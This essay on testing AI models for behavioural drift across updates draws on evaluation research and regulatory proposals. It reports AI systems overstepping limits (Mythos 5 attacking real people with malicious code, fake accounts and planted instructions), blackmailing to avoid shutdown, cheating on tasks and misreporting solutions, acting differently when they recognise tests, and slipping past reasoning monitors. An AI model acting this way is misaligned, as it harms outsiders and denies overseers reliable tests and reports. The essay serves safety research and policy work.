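The institute's 100 exercises grew out of an incident in July 2026. During a security exercise, Mythos 5 acted against real people in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe run, it submitted a malicious change to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted instructions to try to trick other AI coding assistants. The model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

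Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the 95% range is about 11% to 35%, even assuming the runs were independent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore recreated the situation at the institute in simulation, where the model could not harm anyone.

They started from a summary of the work so far, like those long-running agents use when their input grows too long. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model carry on with simulated tools or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to carry on, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added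 a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Tests that consist only of questions can fail to show how a model will act. A model can correctly say that an action is not permitted and then take that action in the middle of a long task. A developer who only asked two versions what was permitted could find no difference between one that respected the limits and one that didn't.

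In the 100 exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. When a model didn't complete an attack, they read its written reasoning to see why it stopped.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not attacking in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
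| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same attack rate, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected an attack to be difficult. If a later version became better at overcoming those difficulties, its rate could rise without any change in its willingness to attack. Opus 4.8 often ran out of input space and might have attacked more often in longer tests. A rate of harmful actions can therefore partly measure skill, so testers need to know why a model held back as well as how often.

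The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer Claude models is too large to be chance, but a difference as small as 1% versus 0% could easily be. If only the 100 scenarios count as independent, a model that scores 0% could still have a true rate as high as about 3%.

### Did the newer models improve, or recognise the test?

In 2% of the exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as an alignment test. The newer Claude models showed much higher awareness of being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness explains the fall.

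A simple model shows how awareness can distort a comparison. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, w its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the rest. If the model behaves in real use as it does when it doesn't recognise a test, u is the rate that matters. The testers see

T = a·w + (1 − a)·u

Suppose the sales assistant misleads customers in 4% of replies when it doesn't recognise a test and 1% when it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%. An update raises the rate in real use to 6%, and the new version recognises 60% of the tests, so its measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%. The test shows a slight improvement, although the assistant now misleads real customers 50% more often.

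If the new version had still recognised only 20% of the tests, its measured rate would have risen to 5.0%. The measured change would have been too small but in the right direction. Keeping the prompts the same is therefore not enough, because an update can change how a model interprets them.

The same formula gives a rough check on the fall in attack rate from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised the test and otherwise attacked 60% of the time. It would have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs for awareness to explain the whole fall. That rate is very high, so some real improvement is plausible. But nobody can rule out awareness from the written reasoning alone, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it has.

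*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment on two successive models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Each worked on a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%, but lowered Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The newer version therefore appeared to have improved by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 with it. The experiment used a single environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

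A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without thinking that anyone is testing its conduct. This could make it behave worse than it would in real use, since it would expect no real person to be harmed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more attacks by Astra than by earlier OpenAI models. Some of the increase might reflect this suspicion, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

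Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the setting simulated. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Its arguments for that belief were often poor. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured continuing the attack.

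### More realistic tests and internal readings

If models' awareness of being tested distorts the results, evaluators can try to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI has had some success doing this with replayed conversations, but it is harder with agents. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the July incident because the model suspected a simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

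Realistic tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI had given agents live internet access to match what a real attacker would have, and Mythos 5 reached real people through it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI paused its riskiest security tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they run. A simulated internet is safer, but it gives the model more chances to notice that something is wrong.

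Another response is to look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model. For its latest models, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

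These readings can show a developer that awareness has risen between two versions, even if neither model's output mentions it. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In the formula, the readings help to estimate a but not w or u. A developer could sort runs by awareness and compare the two versions only where neither recognised the test. This would still require accurate readings, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August risk report that awareness may be more common than it believes.

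### Judges that misread the answers

Tests with thousands of responses need automated judges, which can be less reliable when the model being tested has been adapted. In June 2026, researchers who measured both the capability and the safety of fine-tuned models reported that the models sometimes answered safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges were unreliable on these answers. The choice of safety test or judge could even change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

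A judge's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, it flags

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 99.9% ≈ 0.59%

of them, and about 85% of those flags are wrong. If the harmful share doubles to 0.2%, the flagged share rises only to 0.68%. Telling those two apart takes more than 120,000 runs per version, compared with 23,500 for a perfect judge.

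Now suppose the harmful share stays at 0.1%, but fine-tuning gives the model a new style that is harder for the judge to classify. If the judge wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless answers instead of 0.5%, the flagged share rises to 0.79%. The change of style would raise the flagged share more than a real doubling of harm would. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't prevent this, because the judge can make different mistakes on each.

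People can check the answers that the judge flags. In a test with 23,500 runs, the judge would flag about 140, which a small team could read. This check removes most false alarms but can't find the harmful answers that the judge missed, so the team also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

Human readers can be misled too. When automated graders marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice skimmed the transcripts and at first suspected bugs in the graders. On closer reading, peralice found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code. Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning have a similar weakness. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made the actions look acceptable. Judges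 are more reliable when they can inspect what a model did, such as the files it changed, instead of relying on its explanation.

### How much does the wording matter?

Tool names had a large effect on some models in PropensityBench, and the AI's name mattered in an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4. The model played an AI in a fictional story that gave it a chance to sabotage cancer research. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suggest that a different name distances the model from the character its safety training shaped.

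The institute's results for Mythos 5 and other models also depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models frequently answered yes in situations where they attacked. Only three models showed clear evidence of a gap between answer and action when the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

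Context can also determine whether a behaviour appears at all. UK AISI tested whether models would continue acts of sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute advised caution because its tests covered a limited range of misbehaviour and the models were increasingly aware of being tested.

These results are still meaningful, but each rate applies only to the wording and setting tested. To learn whether an update changed a disposition more generally, a developer can write each scenario in many ways, vary the names and the order of the information, and check whether the behavior shifts in the same direction each time. If the updated assistant misleads customers more often than the old one in 38 of 40 wordings, the evidence for drift is much stronger than if it does so only in the original wording.

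### Training to the test

When a model fails a behavioural check, its developer will usually want to train it to pass. Anthropic studied this after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, each giving the AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests.

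Training on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well reduced its rate of misbehaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call training on such scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

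Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The researchers had better results when the training looked less like the test. They wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI had no dilemma of its own and no tools to use. This training lowered the rate on the dilemma tests as much as the larger set of test-like examples had, with a twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved the audit results. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

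Training can change a disposition in cases it didn't cover, but developers can't count on this. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Developers can guard against this with hidden tests that nobody uses in training. In Anthropic's case, the separate audits served this purpose by showing that the improvement was narrow. Publishing such a test can spoil it, since later models may be trained on text about it, so Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before the dilemmas were published.

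Repeated use also weakens a hidden test. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of catching a harmful version. If the developer retrains that version five times without improving it, and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer could limit the number of attempts, or use new hidden tests after each failure and take all the results into account.

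### Do capability tests have the same faults?

Capability tests also have sampling error. The office agent's growth limit allows its score to rise by up to 2 percentage points from 71.8%. By the same formula, reliably detecting a 2-point rise would take about 7,700 tasks per version if each version had its own random sample. The company uses 1,000. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but the suite might still be too small to enforce the limit.

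Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), an assessment by the institute, found that the model performed better as it generated more text while working, and that it was still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget tested. A test with a smaller budget would have understated the model's skill. But the institute's test could have overstated how dangerous the model was in practice, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

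Models recognise capability tests as well. Anthropic has reported internal signs of this awareness on about a quarter of the problems in SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, and in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Awareness matters less in capability tests, unless a model deliberately does badly, because recognising a programming problem as a test doesn't supply the solution. In a test of honesty or restraint, recognising the test may be enough for a model to choose the answer the testers want.

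Capability tests are easier to mark, since a computer can often check whether a program works or a proof is valid. It can't so easily check whether an answer was misleading or an action was authorised. UK AISI calls determining whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do. The difference is smaller for conduct that leaves a clear record. For example, checking whether an agent deleted a file without permission is about as easy as checking whether its program runs, provided someone has recorded what it was allowed to delete.

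## What behavioural checks could be added to a limit on growth, and at what cost?

The most direct way to close the gap in the growth test is to add a second condition. Someone first draws up a list of protected traits, meaning kinds of harmful behaviour that must not become more common, such as acting without permission or misleading a customer. Let Dᵢ(M) be the rate at which version M shows trait i. A changed version M′ then passes only if

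C(M′) − C(M) ≤ d, and Dᵢ(M′) − Dᵢ(M) ≤ e for every protected trait i

The hypothetical office agent meets the first condition, because its score rose by 0.3 points and the limit is 2. Its rate of unauthorised risky actions rose by 0.38 percentage points, from 0.02% to 0.4%, so it fails the second condition if e is 0.1 percentage points. If e is 1 percentage point, it passes, even though such actions have become 20 times as common. That limit might suit a milder and more frequent fault, such as flattering the user, so each trait needs its own value of e.

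The rule also has to specify whether uncertainty counts for or against an update. In the paired test of the sales assistant, the share of replies that misled customers was 1.5 percentage points higher for the new version, with a 95% range of 0.5 to 2.5. If e is 2 points, the best estimate is within the limit, but the top of the range is not. A rule that blocks an update only when testers have proved a breach rewards developers who test little, because small tests rarely prove one. If the top of the range must stay within e, a developer who wants to release the update has a reason to test more. With 1,600 questions instead of 400, the same estimate would have a range of about 1.0 to 2.0, and the update would just pass.

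### Which version should be the reference?

After the first update, M could be either a fixed reference, which is the version that assessors originally examined, or a moving reference, which is the version just before the latest change. Suppose the sales assistant misleads customers in 3.0% of replies, e is 0.5 points, and the company makes 20 updates that each add 0.1 points. Every update passes against a moving reference, yet the rate rises to 5.0%. With a fixed reference, the sixth update fails because it brings the total increase to 0.6 points.

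Small steps are also harder to measure than their sum. The 400-question test had a standard error of 0.5 points, so a step of 0.1 points would be indistinguishable from noise. The total change of 2 points is four standard errors, so it would be easy to detect.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the same weakness in California and New York laws that let developers decide which changes are large enough to disclose. In their example, a developer assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be substantially different, but the developer has not had to disclose anything if it judged each change immaterial under its own criteria. The paper is mainly about growing capability in systems that companies use internally, but changes in disposition can accumulate in the same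 way.

Comparison with a fixed reference can miss the loss of an earlier improvement. Suppose one update cuts the rate of misleading replies from 3.0% to 1.0%, and the next raises it back to 3.0%. The second update passes because the rate is no higher than it was originally, but a comparison with the previous version would catch the increase. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for makers of medical devices that use AI, recommends both comparisons.

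Eventually the original version becomes a poor reference, because the product now does things the original never could. The developer then needs a new reference, but should adopt one only after a full assessment. Otherwise it could reset the measured drift to zero whenever it liked. American device law works roughly like this. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* requires them to compare it with the existing device as the FDA cleared or approved it, before any changes made under a plan agreed in advance. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after it has received its own clearance.

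### Which changes count as harmful?

A limit on all drift, in either direction, would remove the need to decide which changes are bad, but it would also block safety repairs. If e is 0.5 points, an update that cuts misleading replies from 3.0% to 1.0% would fail because it changes the rate by 2 points. The limit would also block much of the personalisation that users want. For example, a manager who tells her agent to stop asking before it moves a meeting is requesting a change in disposition.

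The combined rule limits only increases in harmful behaviour, so it allows repairs, but someone has to decide which behaviours are harmful. "Acts more independently" is too broad to be a protected trait, since the manager welcomes an assistant that handles meetings independently but would object if it deleted files that way. "Deletes files without permission" is specific enough to test, and few people would dispute that an increase is bad.

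Testers can judge a change against at least three standards. The easiest is the previous version, because they can measure a difference without agreeing on what ideal behaviour is. But this comparison misses any fault that both versions share. If a recruitment agent has always rejected people with career breaks, a new version that does so at the same rate passes.

The developer's published specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, avoids that problem. A regulator who enforced it would hold the company to its own promises, much as consumer law does with advertising. The agent that had always mistreated people with career breaks would fail if its developer had promised fair treatment. However, a developer could write a vague specification, or revise it a week before releasing a version that would have broken it. A company that promised a lot would also risk more failures than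 a rival that promised almost nothing.

A legal list of forbidden conduct would apply equally to both companies. It could include fraud, unlawful discrimination and breaking into computers, and legislators would answer to voters for what was on it. But legislation is slow, and the list would probably omit behaviour that is harmful but legal, likely including the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The list works best as a minimum for every version, with drift above that minimum measured against the previous version.

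Critics may object that a regulator who checks a model's dispositions will end up policing its opinions. Suppose "political bias" were a protected trait and an update changed how a model discussed immigration. Whether the regulator blocked or allowed the update, a government would be deciding which political views a widely used product may express, and the next government might decide the opposite. The objection is serious because researchers studying emergent misalignment identify bad character partly by the opinions a model states.

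The binding checks should test a system's conduct rather than its stated opinions. A tester can compare a sales assistant's claims with the product's actual warranty, or an agent's deletions with the permissions it had, without judging anyone's politics. A strange shift in stated opinions could still prompt the developer to test conduct more closely. Some conduct would remain hard to judge. To decide whether an answer about a disputed medical treatment is misleading, a tester has to decide what the evidence supports. Courts already make such judgements about advertising and professional advice, but a regulator would be wise to start with clearer cases.

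### Three triggers and three duties

The combined rule covers how to judge a change but not which changes need judging. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes three triggers to replace vague legal terms such as "material change". The triggers are designed to fit European rules for general-purpose models, and their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
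|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Re-evaluate the model fully |
| Drift | A large enough difference in the model's outputs on a big set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing between models, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

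The capability trigger also covers at least one disposition, the tendency to refuse. The coding agent whose refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it accumulated memories would need a full re-evaluation, provided someone ran the safety tests with those memories in place.

The sales fine-tune would face much lighter requirements. It leaves the model's skills unchanged, and there is no reason to expect the model to refuse more or fewer requests than before. It changes the model's weights, which aren't on the list of components. At most it would set off the drift trigger, and the company would update its documentation and continue misleading customers.

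Harmful drift might not set off even this trigger. Abraham and Bucknall's examples of drift include a shift in embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and a change in how reliably a model follows a required output format. Both measure how much the outputs change, whether or not the change is harmful. A friendlier tone could set off the trigger by shifting every reply a little. A rise in misleading replies from 3.0% to 4.5% might hardly move the average, because it adds only 15 misleading replies per 1,000.

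A simple amendment would require full re-evaluation when any protected trait rises by more than e, just as for a significant change in refusals. The drift trigger could remain as an alarm that takes little effort to run and catches changes in traits not on the protected list. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their system depends on choices about which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much, and leave those choices open.

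Nobody needs to run a test to know the component trigger applies, which is its main strength. A company that rewrites its system prompt must disclose the edit even if it believes the edit is harmless. The trigger therefore covers scaffold changes that rules based on training computation don't cover. Stored memory isn't on the list of components, though, and adding every saved note would overwhelm the regulator with logs, many of them private.

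### Can outsiders tell which version is running?

A behavioural check is of little use if the company tests one version of a model and its customers get another. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models to other firms' software, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They checked whether an outsider could match the model that answers a request to the safety evaluation published for it. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to make the match.

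Part of the problem is that model names don't always identify the version tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the report which dated version produced each result. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic came closest to matching the tested model with the one in use, because it named a fixed version in its evaluation. But outsiders still couldn't confirm that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers in use were the ones Anthropic had tested.

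Suppose a regulator approves a sales assistant, and six months later a consumer group finds that it misleads more customers than the published results suggest. The company might have changed the model or the prompt, or the original tests might have missed the behaviour. The group can't tell which, and it can't run a paired comparison because it can't obtain the approved version. Enforcement would then depend on the company's word or on a legal power to inspect its records.

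Such a power might help a lot. The study covers only what companies make public, so they may have internal records linking each test to a version. One researcher did all the scoring, though a co-author later audited the evidence behind it.

The technical obstacle seems small. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if they do. An evaluator can record the hash and later check that the same deployment is still running. For a behavioural rule, the hash would have to cover the prompts and classifiers as well as the weights. A regulator would also need some assurance that the hash it received was genuine.

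Contracts are a further obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad bans on using their models to compete with them. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company.

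### Explaining a change as well as detecting it

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) propose that developers explain behavioural shifts as well as measure them. In their framework, a shift has occurred when a measured behaviour changes by more than a set threshold from one checkpoint to the next. The developer should then write a transition report that says what changed, how the intervention caused it, and what could reverse it.

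To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms. They then gave both versions 93 prompts describing emergencies. The original model recommended urgent care for 29.0% of them and the fine-tuned one for 10.8%. The drop of about 18 points (95% range 8.6 to 29.0) exceeded their threshold of 10.

Any fine-tuning might have had this effect, so the researchers also trained a placebo by fine-tuning a copy of the original in the same way on correct advice. Its urgent-care rate did not change significantly, so the bad advice was responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

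Next, the researchers looked inside the models. In one representative prompt, about a headache, the word "mild" gained more influence on the response after fine-tuning than any other word. Across the prompts, the two versions' activations differed most in the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's activations at that layer into the fine-tuned model raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, while doing so at an early layer had no significant effect. From these tests, a developer would learn roughly where the change occurred and have a possible way to repair it.

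The researchers made the model worse on purpose and report no separate test of its medical skill, so the example is only an illustration and doesn't show that capability limits would miss this kind of change. It also shows that a comparison with the previous version guarantees little. The original model failed to recommend urgent care in 71% of emergencies, and an update that kept that rate would count as no shift. Because the definition compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, a drift made up of 20 small steps would never require a report.

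Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that testing alone isn't enough because it shows that behaviour has changed but not why, so developers can't anticipate the next change or aim a repair at the cause. This is a good reason to investigate a failed update, but a weaker reason to demand an explanation of every update, since a developer can withdraw a bad version before understanding it. The analysis also needs access to the model's internals, and parts of it take more computation as models grow. The placebo is easier to adopt because it requires one extra fine-tuning run, and a developer can use it to tell whether the new data or the training process caused the change.

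### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the manufacturer of a medical device to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, changes made according to it need no further application.

The 2024 guidance recommends that the plan have three parts, and the FDA's August 2025 version keeps them. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The third assesses benefits and risks, including the cumulative effect of the changes. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

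A plan for the sales assistant might allow monthly retraining on new conversations. The company would promise that misleading replies will rise by no more than 0.5 points over either the approved version or the latest one, measured on questions withheld from the people doing the training.

The guidance also covers changes that resemble memory. A manufacturer should say whether changes happen automatically, and whether they apply to every device or vary by site or patient. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests defining boundaries within which the device may adapt. The plan for an office agent could likewise limit how far any user's stored notes may alter the agent's behaviour, without anyone having to approve each note.

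The approach fits general-purpose AI less well. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that manufacturers can verify, and medical software usually has a narrow purpose, such as finding a particular condition in a scan. Nobody can list everything a general assistant does. Training on insecure code changed how models talked about philosophy, which no plan for a coding update would have covered. The FDA partly addresses this in its guidance by asking manufacturers to test characteristics that a change might affect as well as those it is meant to improve. For a general-purpose model, that means testing every protected trait after any change to the weights, however narrow its aim.

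### What the tests would cost

Memory is the most expensive thing to test, because it changes constantly and differs between users. Suppose a company hosts 10,000 office agents, each with a memory that changes daily. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the rate of one trait takes about 2,300 runs per version. Testing every memory every day would take 23 million runs, which would cost $1.15 million a day at 5 cents each. Testing one update to the agents' shared model would cost $115.

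Even testing the shared model can be a burden for a small developer, though a leading AI company could absorb the cost. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in how often a trait appears takes about 23,500 runs. If each run is a long agent task costing $2, that is $47,000 per trait. A five-person company that fine-tunes a model monthly and checks ten traits each time would spend $5.6 million a year.

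It would be better to reduce the work of testing than to exempt small developers. An exemption would be simple, but small fine-tunes can do a lot of damage, and the company with the sales assistant might well qualify. The original developer could supply tests and simulated tools to everyone who adapts its model. Regulators could also choose which traits to test based on how the model will be used, since a sales assistant needs a test of honesty with customers but hardly needs one for sabotaging AI research. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist such rules because of compliance costs and exposure to audits. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

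False alarms require extra tests and can also delay urgent fixes. Suppose an update that closes a security hole fails an honesty test by chance. If the company holds it back, customers stay exposed to hackers while the testers try again. A workable rule would let the company release such a fix at once and test it within a few days, with the old version ready to restore. The rule would also have to limit how often a company could do this, so that it couldn't treat every update as urgent.

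Developers can tune their models to pass tests they know, and shared tests make this problem worse. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a provider might optimise for the reference prompts while its model drifts in ways those prompts don't test. They suggest rotating the tests and giving qualified outsiders private ones, which they expect would reduce the problem without eliminating it. The FDA guidance similarly asks manufacturers how they will avoid learning too much about test data they reuse.

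Paired comparison depends on asking both versions the same questions, so a developer that rotates the questions needs to be able to run the reference version on the new ones. If it has kept only the old scores, it can't tell whether a change in the rate comes from the model or the questions.

### Cheaper than testing everything

Developers can match the amount of testing to the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends first analysing the likely impact of each safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, which check that specific functions still work as before. A change to a robot's core behaviour or physical authority may need a new evaluation of the whole system. For the office agent, developers might run a few hundred questions after correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt, and the full set after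 giving the agent permission to send payments.

This relies on someone recognising in advance which changes are minor. OpenAI misjudged the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it expected to be fairly subtle. Running a full comparison with the fixed reference on set dates, whatever has changed since the last one, would limit how long such a mistake could go unnoticed.

Sampling makes memory affordable. If the company tests 50 of its 10,000 memories each week, it needs 115,000 runs and spends $5,750. Suppose 5% of the memories have made their agents behave worse. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

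1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If only ten of the 10,000 memories have had this effect, the chance falls to about 5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a problem that affects many users, but it will probably miss one that affects a few badly.

Continuous monitoring can cover all 10,000 agents, but it requires reading users' private work, and some harm may occur before monitoring detects it. Kwon and Casper add that more intensive oversight places a greater burden on companies, and that regulators or auditors need enough technical expertise to interpret what they see.

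Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, limits how long the harm continues. The drifted office agent took 760 more unauthorised risky actions a week than before, or about 109 a day. If monitoring takes three days to confirm the increase and restoring the old version takes another day, the agent will take about 430 extra actions in that time. If the company takes a month to notice, the total exceeds 3,000. Rollback also can't recover a file that has no backup or recall an email. And the company has to restore the part of the system that caused the drift, because restoring old weights won't help if the cause is a note in the agent's memory.

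A company can clear each agent's memory on a schedule without running any tests, which stops drift from accumulated memory building up for longer than the interval between resets. How well this works depends on how quickly drift appears, which varied between experiments. In Shao and colleagues' simulated customer service, the agent behaved steadily until about round 60, so a reset every 50 rounds might have prevented the decline. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents that kept learning from harmless tasks became less safe in the early steps and then levelled off. Monthly resets would do little for such an agent, because it would soon become as unsafe as before.

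The company could instead reset each agent to a memory that someone has reviewed, which would keep useful details such as a customer's delivery address and drop the lesson that refunds earn five-star ratings.
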